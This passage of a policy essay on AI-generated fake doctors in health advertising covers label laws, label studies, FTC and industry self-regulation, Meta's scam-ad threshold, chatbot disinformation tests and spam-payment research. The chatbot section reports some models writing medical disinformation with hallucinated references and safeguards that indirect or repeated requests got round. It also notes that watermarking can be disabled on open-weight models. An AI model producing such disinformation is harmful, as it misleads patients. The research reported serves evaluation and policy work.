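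The success of the 10-pound disclosure shows that this conclusion is too sweeping. A disclosure can work if it replaces the false impression with a specific fact. Most required disclaimers don't do that, partly because legislators write one sentence for thousands of products and can't know the relevant fact about each.

### The new AI-label laws

A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they actually know is in it. A synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but is not recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

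That definition fits an invented doctor well, but not a copy of a real one, such as the altered David Taylor-Robinson who recommended a probiotic on TikTok, because viewers can recognise the real person. The real Taylor-Robinson has to rely on other laws, including those against impersonation.

The EU's AI Act has almost the opposite gap. Article 50 requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. This plainly covers the copied professor, but the act's definition of a deepfake may not cover an invented doctor. Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, whether or not the person shown exists. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies whose generators are already on the market more time to add the marks.

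South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes companies that offer generative AI responsible for labelling, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. The Act does not directly bind customers who use these services to make advertisements. In December 2025 the government announced plans to close this gap by requiring people who post AI-generated advertisements to label them and forbidding anyone to remove the labels. Fake experts promoting food and medicines were one of the main reasons for the plans.

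California came closest to a rule written for synthetic health providers with SB 1146, but a legislative committee held the bill in August 2026 and it did not become law. The state's AB 489, which covers AI tools that falsely imply a medical licence, remains in force.

### "Made by AI" and "false"

An AI label shows how someone made a video, not whether the video is true. A hospital can use a generated presenter to give accurate advice about insulin, which viewers will reject if they treat "made by AI" as "false". They may also believe Terrill Mark Wright, a real doctor who endorsed a diet pill without any studies of it, if they treat the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

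One small experiment suggests that recognizing AI-generated text is a separate skill from recognizing false claims. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish students one of three AI-generated conversations about exercise and mental health. On a seven-point scale, students rated the accurate conversation 5.30 for credibility, compared with 3.73 for a version that claimed exercise "detoxifies the brain" and 3.36 for one about electromagnetic fields from muscles.

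Students who were more willing to admit that their own views on health might be wrong rated the two false versions lower than other students did, but not the accurate one. They were no better at recognising that AI was involved, which about 62% of all the students did. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that teaching people to judge content may help more than teaching them to detect AI. But their study didn't test a label, and students in their teens and twenties are not the main market for fake menopause remedies.

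Experiments with actual labels have given mixed results. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". People therefore took the AI label as a mild warning about accuracy, even though it did not indicate whether a headline was true.

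In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that change or to how accurate people thought the arguments were.

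The two results are compatible. Readers have to take a headline on trust, so doubts about its source matter, but they can weigh the reasons in a policy argument no matter who wrote it. A synthetic doctor relies on both trust and reasons, so a label might weaken the doctor's authority but leave the explanation about berries and blood sugar as persuasive as before.

A warning may also fail to remove a video's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

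None of these three label studies tested an advertisement with a synthetic doctor, so the closest evidence is still the FTC's research on testimonials, which suggests that a label's wording will matter a great deal. Viewers have to work out what "contains AI-generated content" implies, as they do with "results not typical", and they may suppose that AI only cleaned up the lighting or the sound. "This doctor does not exist" would be closer to "the average user loses 10 pounds" because it would replace the false impression with the relevant fact, although viewers still wouldn't know whether the berries work.

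A seller who does add a label might also try to use it as a legal defence. For almost thirty years, advertisers could pair an extraordinary testimonial with "results not typical", and the disclaimer protected them more than their customers. An AI label could do the same if officials or courts decided that it excused whatever the synthetic doctor says. A label is not evidence for a health claim, and lawmakers should state expressly that it is no defence to a charge of deception.

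### Honest people label, and others do not

The more serious problem is that people who sell supplements with invented doctors are unlikely to label their videos, because the doctors help sales only when viewers think they are real. Someone willing to claim falsely that berries cure diabetes is unlikely to give up that advantage to avoid a $1,000 fine, particularly if nobody knows who he is. The owners of the 84 Facebook accounts where Maldita.es found AI-generated doctors face the same choice.

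Partial compliance could even help fraudsters. Suppose someone watches 100 health videos, 60 with real doctors and 40 with synthetic ones, and 10 of the synthetic videos are fraudulent. Under a labeling law, half of the people who make synthetic videos comply, and none of those who comply are fraudsters.

| | No labels | Half of synthetic videos labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Videos without a label | 100 | 80 |
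| Share of these with a real doctor | 60% | 75% |
| Share of these that are fraudulent | 10% | 12.5% |

Once the law takes effect, a viewer has more reason to believe that the doctor in an unlabelled video is real. But the video is also slightly more likely to be fraudulent, because only honest videos have been labelled.

People seem to trust unlabeled content more when other content is labeled. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels on AI-generated images made people more doubtful of the false claims that accompanied them, as intended, but also of the true ones. When some images were labeled, people also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Researchers had already found a similar effect with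 fact-checkers' warnings on news stories, and called it the implied truth effect.

The experimenters used genuine photographs, which did not need an AI label. A fraudster's unlabelled deepfake would also look genuine to viewers. Fraudsters gain more from omitting labels as the public gets better at looking for them.

### A missing label as evidence

Label laws may still be useful to regulators, even if they do little for viewers. An official enforcing New York's law has to show that the performer is synthetic, that the advertisement doesn't say so, and that whoever produced it knew the performer was synthetic. This doesn't require assessing the berry seller's evidence or consulting a diabetes specialist. Anyone can see that the label is missing, and a person who typed a description of a doctor into a video generator would struggle to deny knowing that the doctor was invented.

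The penalties are low for a single advertisement, but a thousand videos could cost the seller almost $5 million if the state could find him and a court counted each video separately.

The weak point of a label law is the need to prove that the doctor in a video is synthetic. A seller can claim that she is a real person who prefers to stay anonymous, and a good generated video may contain nothing visible that disproves this. Britain's ban on doctors' endorsements avoids the need for such proof.

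Embedded watermarks, which are patterns that software can detect but people don't notice, can help with this. Google's SynthID marks images, sound, video and text from the company's AI models. In images, it makes tiny changes to the pixels that a matching detector can recognise. Google designed these changes to survive common edits such as cropping and compression.

In text, SynthID embeds a watermark through the choice of words. A language model usually has several plausible candidates for the next word. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score that looks random, then makes the model more likely to choose candidates with high scores. One word is too little to reveal the watermark, but over several hundred words the average score is higher than chance would produce, and someone with the key can measure the difference. The method works poorly on very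 short texts and on factual answers where only one word is correct. Thorough rewriting also weakens the signal.

A detected watermark gives an investigator strong evidence that the doctor in a video is synthetic, even if the seller has removed every visible label. It also identifies the company whose tool produced the video, and that company may have the customer's account and payment details. The watermark doesn't name the customer, so a regulator would need the legal power to demand those records. The records could also reveal that one customer was behind many apparently unrelated accounts.

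The absence of a watermark proves much less. The seller may have used a generator that doesn't add one, or damaged the mark by editing the video heavily. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch watermarking off, since it is usually a separate step in the software. Article 50 requires providers to mark their output, but a provider outside the EU with no business there has little reason to comply. Watermarks are therefore most likely to expose sellers who use the big commercial tools and make little effort to hide it. The toenail-fungus advertisement with a four-toed foot suggests that many sellers are this careless.

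## Has industry self-regulation worked?

Advertisers began policing one another more than a century ago, partly to protect their own trade. A reader who had wasted a dollar because of one false advertisement was less likely to believe the next, even if it was true.

In 1911 the trade magazine *Printers' Ink* published a model state law that made it a misdemeanour to publish an advertisement containing an untrue, deceptive or misleading statement of fact. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. The model law was stricter than the Sherley Amendment, which Congress passed for medicine labels a year later. Most states eventually adopted some version, but several weakened it by requiring proof that the advertiser knew the statement was false.

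Local advertising clubs set up vigilance committees, which grew into the Better Business Bureaus. When someone complained about an advertisement, the bureau investigated and asked the advertiser to change it. If the advertiser refused, the bureau could warn the public or take its evidence to a prosecutor. Few cases reached court, because changing a line of copy was much cheaper than fighting a criminal charge and advertisers usually complied when threatened.

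The bureaus mostly evaluated their own work, and nobody measured how much false advertising they prevented. Plenty certainly continued. Raladam, for example, sold Marmola, its thyroid remedy for weight loss, throughout the bureaus' early years. A local department store's customers and suppliers would hear about a complaint, but a mail-order company in another state had much less to fear.

Some publishers acted on their own. The *Ladies' Home Journal* stopped accepting patent medicine advertisements in 1892, well before any federal law required honest labels. In 2001, FTC staff collected six weight-loss advertisements from the same magazine.

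### A list of impossible claims

Those six came from the FTC's sample of 300 weight-loss advertisements, which led to the closest thing we have to a test of self-regulation. *Weight-Loss Advertising* (Cleland, Gross and colleagues, 2002) found that nearly 40% of the advertisements made an obviously false claim, and another 15% made claims that were very likely false or lacked adequate support.

Many of these claims were easy to spot. In one testimonial, a woman said she had gone from 268 pounds to 148 in seven weeks without changing how she ate. She would have needed to burn 8,571 more calories a day than she consumed, which even a complete fast would not achieve. *Cosmopolitan* and eight other publications ran the advertisement.

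In 1997, the FTC wrote to more than 100 publishers asking them to do better, but the letters had little effect. Most of the media also ignored a campaign in 2000 by a coalition of scientists, companies and public agencies. However, ABC, CBS and NBC made advertisers submit evidence for their claims before broadcast, and *Good Housekeeping* refused dubious weight-loss advertisements.

The FTC's *Deception in Weight-Loss Advertising Workshop* (2003) records that publishers at the agency's November 2002 workshop objected to screening more advertisements mainly because they lacked the expertise. Advertising staff had little time to decide whether to run an advertisement and could not judge the science. The magazine publishers' association said that magazine employees did not "read" advertisements at all. In a survey of cable companies, 75% said they had a department for clearing advertisements,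 but only 17% used the guidelines their trade group had written.

The FTC's answer was to do the scientific work for them. Ten experts at the workshop considered which common claims were impossible for non-prescription pills, supplements, creams, patches and similar products. The agency then asked the media to refuse advertisements claiming that such a product:

- takes off two pounds or more a week for at least a month without diet or exercise
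- causes substantial weight loss however much the customer eats
- causes permanent weight loss, even after the customer stops using it
- causes substantial weight loss by blocking the absorption of fat or calories
- safely takes off more than three pounds a week for over a month without medical supervision
- causes substantial weight loss when worn on the body or rubbed into the skin
- causes substantial weight loss for everyone

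In February 2003, FTC chairman Timothy Muris began asking cable companies to screen for these claims. In December, the FTC offered thousands of free copies of *Bogus Weight Loss Claims* (2003), its booklet for advertising staff.

A trade group for companies that sell through infomercials objected to the list, arguing that science changes and that the context of each advertisement matters. A supplement makers' association supported it but worried that advertisers would treat anything not listed as allowed.

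### Did the list work?

From February to May 2004, a contractor collected 1,156 advertisements from television, radio, newspapers, magazines and tabloids. It kept 293 after removing duplicates and advertisements for products that the list did not cover. The FTC's *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) reports that 15% of these made at least one of the seven claims. For comparison, FTC staff selected the 98 advertisements from the 2001 sample that were for similar products in similar media, and 49% of those had made at least one of the claims.

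| Measure | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one listed claim | 48 of 98 (49%) | 45 of 293 (15%) |
| Two pounds a week without diet or exercise | 42 of 98 (43%) | 16 of 293 (5%) |
| At least one listed claim, selected women's magazines only | 6 of 13 (46%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |

Part of this apparently dramatic improvement probably comes from differences in how the FTC collected the two samples. In 2001, staff included newspaper advertisements only if they mentioned a specific amount of weight loss, and chose some magazines because they had run questionable advertisements before. Both choices probably raised the 2001 rate. The 2004 contractor searched much more broadly, monitoring about 635 print publications.

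FTC staff also reviewed every 2004 advertisement that the contractor had marked as making a listed claim, and cleared 19 of them because the claim was not explicit enough. The survey describes no similar review of the advertisements that the contractor had passed, so this check could only lower the rate. Without those 19 changes, the 2004 figure would be 22%, still less than half the 2001 figure.

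In the magazines, the number of different advertisements with a listed claim fell only from six to five. The rate fell mostly because the magazines ran many more advertisements without one. Advertisers may have rewritten their copy to pass screening, but a change in the market could also explain the increase.

The FTC acknowledged that it could not tell how much of the improvement its campaign had caused. It had brought more than 100 weight-loss cases in the previous ten years, which may have deterred some advertisers. The FDA's ban on supplements containing ephedra, a popular weight-loss ingredient, took effect midway through the 2004 survey and may have changed which products companies advertised. Sellers may also have moved their worst claims to the internet, which the survey excluded because no publisher screened ads there.

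Advertisers may instead have kept the message and dropped the numbers. Claims that were not on the list remained common. In 2004, 18% of the advertisements said or implied that a medical professional recommended the product, sometimes by showing a person in a lab coat. The figure for 2001 was 22%, but that sample included more kinds of product. In 2004, 44% said that tests had shown the product to work, whereas 21% of the 2001 advertisements in the same media called a product clinically proven. The questions and products differed too much to prove an increase, but there is no sign in the figures that advertisers had become more honest in general.

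The list probably changed what advertisers wrote. The clearest drop was in the claim about losing two pounds a week, which was specific enough for someone with no scientific training to recognise. Whether readers were better off depends on what replaced that claim. A phrase like "works fast" is less misleading than "30 pounds in 30 days", but it can still help sell a useless pill.

The effect did not last well. At one point, a run of listed claims in print left an FTC official "disappointed", according to The Tan Sheet's *FTC “Disappointed” By Abundance Of Red Flag Weight-Loss Ads*. In *Missing the Mark*, Schein, Avery and Eisenberg (2021) later studied national magazine and television advertisements from 2010 and 2011 and concluded that the voluntary programme had failed to stop the deceptive claims. They also suggest that manufacturers used other creative content to convey similar messages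 without attracting scrutiny.

The FTC later described the campaign's effect more confidently. In *Protecting Consumers from False and Deceptive Advertising of Weight-Loss Products*, Engle (2014) told the Senate that the campaign had "resulted in" the fall to 15%, a causal claim that the original survey had avoided. Engle added that recent monitoring suggested the trend was continuing. The agency had just reissued the same seven claims as "Gut Check" and sent them to media companies again.

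There is some evidence of a lasting benefit. In his history of the FTC's campaign, Cleland notes that some of the worst weight-loss claims of earlier decades no longer appear on some major online platforms. He doesn't say whether the platforms refused those claims or sellers found better ones.

### Competitors as police

The main self-regulatory body for US advertising is the National Advertising Division, which the advertising industry and the Better Business Bureaus set up in 1971. It relies heavily on competitors, who often know a product well enough to see what is wrong with a claim.

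A case usually begins when a company complains about a rival's advertisement. The company may send evidence that the claim is false. The division invites the advertiser to respond, considers what message the advertisement conveys, and decides whether the advertiser's evidence supports it. This is close to the FTC's approach, but the division cannot fine anyone. It publishes its decision and, if the evidence falls short, recommends that the advertiser change or drop the claim. An advertiser who disagrees can appeal to a review board.

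If the advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the decision, the division can refer the case to the FTC. The agency doesn't have to act, but a referral brings the advertisement and a record of the dispute to its attention. A company that expects an investigation has good reason to cooperate. The Better Business Bureaus once used state prosecutors in the same way.

Health companies have used this system less than they could. At the 2002 workshop, the division's representative said that businesses had been slow to complain about weight-loss products and supplements, perhaps because nobody wanted to "make waves". A company that attacks a rival's evidence may attract questions about its own. The weight-loss company Jenny Craig said it had to decide whether complaints were worth the staff time. An exercise equipment manufacturer pointed out that the worst advertisers were often small overseas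 businesses with nothing at risk in the United States. The division agreed that self-regulation did not suit companies like these, or companies with nothing truthful to say about their product.

The process could also be too slow. The infomercial trade group sent questionable programmes to a five-member board, and then to the division if the board found a violation. Customers could keep buying the product throughout. Workshop participants discussed a faster unit for weight-loss claims, but nobody had agreed to pay for it. From 2006, a supplement trade association did fund extra reviews of supplement advertising for some years.

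In August 2026, a vice president of the National Advertising Division said of AI-generated influencers that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits" (MediaPost, *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, 2026). Like the FTC's rule against fake reviews, this reasoning doesn't require anyone to test the product. It would also cover an AI-generated doctor who describes results in her own patients, because she has no patients.

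A legitimate supplement company could cite this position in a complaint about a rival's AI-generated customers, and a rival with a brand to protect might stop using them. The anonymous berry seller would have no reason to respond to such a complaint.

### Meta and the 95% threshold

Online platforms now hold the position that magazines and television stations held in 2003. They write their own advertising rules, which generally forbid scams, and use software to enforce them. They also earn money from the advertisements they are supposed to refuse.

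In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta. Late in 2024, the company had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including banned medical products. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its software put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher, and charged higher prices to those it suspected but was less sure about.

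Any such threshold balances the harm of banning an honest advertiser, *H*, against the harm of leaving a fraudster in business, *F*. If *p* is the probability of fraud, a ban does less harm on average than doing nothing when *p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *H*. When *p* is 95%, the two sides are equal if *H* is 19 times *F*. A company that cared only about these harms would therefore choose a 95% threshold if it thought one wrongful ban was as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business.

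If the software accurately rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, 900 of them are fraudsters. Meta lets all 900 keep their accounts to avoid banning the 100 honest businesses with the same rating. That may be reasonable if the only choice is between a permanent ban and nothing, since a ban can ruin a small business. But Meta could also pause an advertisement until the advertiser proves its identity or produces evidence. The television networks did something similar when they asked for evidence before broadcast.

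Meta instead charged suspicious advertisers more. The company said this made them less competitive in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. Higher prices may well reduce the number of scam advertisements, but a seller with a large profit margin can afford the increase, and Meta then earns more from an advertiser it suspects of fraud.

Meta disputed the figures and says the report distorts its motives. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but the company did not give Reuters a corrected figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall may mean that users saw fewer scams, but it may also mean that scams became harder to recognise or that users became less likely to report them.

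The documents also help explain why a regulator's threat may influence Meta less than it did a local newspaper. Reuters reported that Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while it earned about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk. A company that considered only those figures would keep the advertisements. Santa Clara County's lawsuit could change that calculation if it succeeds.

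Meta has also had trouble getting advertisers to disclose their use of AI. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI's software flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-generated media, and 70% of that media looked designed to pass as real. The company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its software may have flagged some genuine images, but even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would still be only about one in 800. The study covered named brands, which suggests that sellers with a reputation to protect rarely disclose AI use either.

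### Do AI developers refuse?

AI developers can act earlier than platforms by making their models refuse to write the false claim. Modi and colleagues measured this in their November 2025 test, which gave six chatbot platforms the same 90 prompts about six false claims, such as "alkaline diets cure cancer" and "vaccines cause autism". An answer counted as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

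| Platform | 30 direct requests | 60 other requests | All 90 | Direct requests in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 0% | Produced some |
| Claude | 0% | 0% | 0% | Refused all |
| Grok | 63% | 58% | 60% | Not tested |
| Gemini | 0% | 97% | 64% | Produced some |
| Copilot | 47% | 77% | 67% | Refused all |
| Meta AI | 47% | 87% | 73% | Produced some |

ChatGPT and Claude show that a developer can make a popular chatbot refuse these requests consistently. Testing with only one kind of request is inadequate. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with almost all the others, so a regulator who tried only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

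Safeguards can get worse as well as better. Between 2023 and 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini improved on direct requests, while Copilot went from refusing all of them to complying with almost half. In the 2025 test, Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT used the closely related GPT-5.1, yet Copilot produced disinformation in two-thirds of cases and ChatGPT in none. The difference may come from the model update, the filters each company adds, or both. A good result for one product is therefore weak evidence that another product built on similar technology will do well.

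The study was small, covered only English text, and relied on two of its authors to judge the answers. The developers have since replaced the models. The six claims are famous myths, which a developer can easily train a model to recognise. The berry seller, however, might ask only for a cheerful advertisement saying his extract "supports healthy blood sugar". Copywriters write sentences like that every day, and the request doesn't show whether the seller has any evidence.

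A second study, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), found even higher rates. It tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and five versions of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and Copilot. DeepSeek-R1 produced medical disinformation in 49 of 50 cases (98%). The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, still did so in 35 of 50 (70%).

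These rates are not comparable with Modi and colleagues' figures, because Yang and colleagues made up to four attempts in each case and counted a success at any stage. Repeated attempts are realistic, though, since someone who wants a false article can easily ask four times. Yang and colleagues also included some topics with no clear answer, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, where a model might reasonably agree to argue one side. They ran the tests in February and March 2025, so the models are old.

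They also asked for two references with each statement and checked them. Between 39% and 73% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model.

Neither study tested whether the tools would generate a synthetic doctor. However, *MediaPost* illustrated an article on AI influencers with a fake medical advertisement, clearly labelled, that Google's Gemini had made. Developers can't simply refuse every picture of a doctor selling something, because that would also block honest uses such as this illustration or a teacher's materials for a class on scams.

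### Why refusing to write is different from refusing to publish

When *Cosmopolitan* turned down an advertisement, the seller lost access to *Cosmopolitan*'s readers. Other magazines might accept it, but they had different readers. Each publisher that screened advertisements therefore protected some people, even if its competitors did nothing.

When Claude refuses to write a false article, the person asking can use Grok instead, and readers will see much the same text. One permissive model is enough to supply every platform, and four of the six chatbots in Modi and colleagues' test would have been good enough for most purposes. Better safeguards at the other two inconvenience people who want false articles and may discourage the less determined, but they don't protect any particular group of readers.

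Self-regulation has worked best when there were few gatekeepers, a clear list of what to refuse, a reputation at stake and a regulator that could step in. The three television networks probably came closest to meeting all four conditions. Platforms and AI developers meet different combinations of them.

| Condition | Advertising platforms | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes, but one permissive model is enough | No, anyone can run a copy |
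| Clear list | Possible for obvious false cures | Possible for famous myths, hard for vague claims | Useful only before release |
| Reputation to lose | Yes, but scams also bring revenue | Yes, especially with business customers | For the developer, not for people who alter the model |
| Regulator behind them | Weak in the US because of Section 230 | Uncertain | Very weak after release |

Platforms have the best chance of repeating the 2003 experiment. A few companies control most online advertising, and their software can compare every new advertisement with a list of impossible claims. The list could immediately include "cures diabetes" and "shrinks tumours in a week". Platforms mainly lack pressure to act, because Section 230 weakens the legal threat that backed the FTC's requests to magazines.

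Developers of closed models, which run only on the developer's computers, have a stronger commercial reason to refuse requests for medical disinformation, because a hospital would not want a chatbot known for writing cancer myths. Modi and colleagues warn that new sources of income, such as advertising in chatbots, could change these incentives. If a supplement company buys advertising in a chatbot, the chatbot's developer will face the same choice that magazine publishers faced.

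Even if an open-weight model behaves perfectly at release, users can change it afterwards. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company can still add filters. But by May 2025 more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek, partly because they could run it privately and keep patients' records on their own computers. A supplement seller can also run it privately, so the first company with a chance to refuse the seller's material may be the platform where it is posted.

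## What happened when sending drug advertisements cost almost nothing?

In 2008, spammers could rent enough computers to send a million emails for a little under $80, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. Many of the emails advertised Viagra and other drugs from online pharmacies that did not ask for a prescription. The software that sent them varied the wording automatically, so a spammer could produce millions of versions of one advertisement. This spam is the closest precedent in health advertising for what generative AI now makes possible.

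### 350 million emails and 28 sales

Much of this spam came from botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how often its emails led to a sale. Some of Storm's infected computers relayed the operators' instructions to others, which sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the web addresses in the instructions that passed through.

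People received the same spam they would have received anyway, except that its links led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but saw an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, and never took money or card details.

Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347,590,389 of these pharmacy emails. About a quarter reached a mail server. The emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales, all but one for "male-enhancement" products. That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The orders would have come to $2,731.88, or just under $100 each.

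A spammer who rented the botnet would have lost a lot of money. Sending the roughly 12.4 million emails needed to make one $100 sale cost about $990, while the commission was at most about $50. Kanich and colleagues calculated that renting would have made sense only at a twentieth of the price. They suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, using other people's computers. The operators' main cost would then have been writing the software, perhaps the wages of two or three good programmers, and each extra email would have cost almost nothing.

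The researchers controlled the links in only about 1.5% of Storm's spam. They estimated that the whole botnet could generate $3.5 million in drug sales a year, about half of which would go to the spammers as commission. This is a rough estimate from 28 attempted purchases in one campaign, and they warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

Generated video can be even cheaper than spam if it spreads. The "thermometer leg" video of David Taylor-Robinson had more than 365,000 views. If it cost $10 to make, that is about $27 per million views, a third of the price of a million rented emails, most of which nobody saw. Few videos spread that widely, though.

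### The CAN-SPAM Act and email filters

The main US law against spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. As Out-Law points out, it allowed unsolicited commercial email. But it required senders to use accurate sender information and subject lines, give a physical address and let people opt out of further messages. A department store could easily comply, but someone advertising prescription drugs through infected computers was very unlikely to give an address.

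By December 2005 the FTC had brought 21 cases under the CAN-SPAM Act, in addition to 62 spam cases before the act. The FTC described three hurdles: finding the spammer, proving that he was legally responsible for the emails, and getting money from him. It still concluded in its report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), that the act was working. It said that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003 and that enforcement had deterred spammers. But according to *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* (Mark, 2005), the agency admitted that better filters might explain more of the decline than the law did.

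The Storm study suggests that filters were very effective. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists. Gmail let about one pharmacy email in 15,000 into the inbox and Yahoo about one in 58,000, while Hotmail let none through. Varying the wording did not help the spammers much, partly because mail providers could also block computers known to send spam. Of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blacklist.

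Filters protected people who used them, but they didn't stop spammers from sending. If a filter blocks nine emails in ten, a spammer can make up the loss by sending ten times as many. By 2008, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

Social media platforms could also look at who is posting, rather than judging each new video on its content. But they have less reason to be strict than email providers, which earn nothing from spam. Meta, for example, earns money from the scam advertisements it accepts.

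### From the email to the pills

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for a part of the spam business that sellers could not easily replace. The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam over three months, visited the sites, and made more than 100 purchases of non-prescription medicines, herbal products, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software.

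One email that researchers traced had the subject line "VIAGRA Official Site". Its link used a web address registered in Russia and led to a shop hosted on a computer in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days after the order, a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

The researchers then worked out how many sellers relied on the same companies, and how hard each company would be to replace.

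| What sellers needed | Who provided it | How easily sellers could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the addresses | About 900 registrars to choose from, and some addresses cost under $1 |
| Hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the sites | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers |
| Goods | 13 suppliers filled the test orders | Suppliers were probably plentiful |
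| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Few banks were willing, and opening an account took days or weeks |

This study found that when advertising was almost free, payment was a bottleneck but delivery and hosting were not.

When someone pays by card, their bank sends the money through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the seller's bank. If the customer later disputes the charge and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank has to cover the loss. Many banks therefore refuse sellers they consider high-risk. Those that accept them often hold back about 10% of the revenue for three to six months.

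The sellers' own records support this finding. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analyzes records of more than $185 million in sales, leaked after rival Russian pharmacy businesses hacked each other. Three payment companies handled 84% of the revenue of two linked businesses, GlavMed and SpamIt. Another business, RX-Promotion, spent only 1.5% of its revenue on web addresses and 0.8% on hosting over seven months in 2010. It kept about 16% as profit, and would still have kept almost 15% if web addresses had doubled in price. But when it could no longer take payments for controlled drugs, it made a loss in at least one month.

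### Closing the sellers' accounts

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, classifying online pharmacies as high-risk and raising the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners also began to complain systematically. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product online and report it to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the effect of these complaints. They tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 businesses that sold drugs or counterfeit software through affiliates. They checked what happened to the next order whenever a business stopped using one of its merchant accounts, the bank accounts that receive card payments.

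| Next order after an account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints harmed the software sellers most. One large software company pursued every business in the market and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Banks that specialised in high-risk customers had little reason to accept a seller certain to bring more complaints. Sellers on Russian-language forums reported that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed, although the test orders show that some found another bank.

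The drug sellers mostly moved to another bank and carried on. Orders were no more likely to fail permanently after a complaint than without one, though the numbers are small. Moving was still expensive, and one affiliate complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". A seller could lose the money its old bank was holding back, in many cases more than $1 million.

The drug trade was larger and more profitable than the software trade, and the complaints against it were less thorough. We therefore can't tell whether drug sellers were inherently harder to stop or had been pursued less persistently than software sellers.

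Sellers also found ways around the complaints. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, so two software sellers kept their bank accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil, the same drug without the brand name.

Other sellers disguised their transactions. Every card payment carries a code for the seller's type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the drug orders had the correct code. By the last two months of the study, about 70% had a false one, such as the code for grocery shops. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

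Some pharmacies began to telephone new customers or demand photo ID to keep investigators from making test purchases. These checks also deterred real customers. One affiliate said only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

### Registrars and certified pharmacies

Attempts to take away sellers' web addresses were less successful. In December 2009 the organisation that runs China's .cn addresses began requiring paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose from about 15 cents to about $10. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) found in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* that spammers stopped registering .cn addresses almost at once. They used up their existing stock over about six weeks and switched to Russian addresses, and the total amount of spam did not change.

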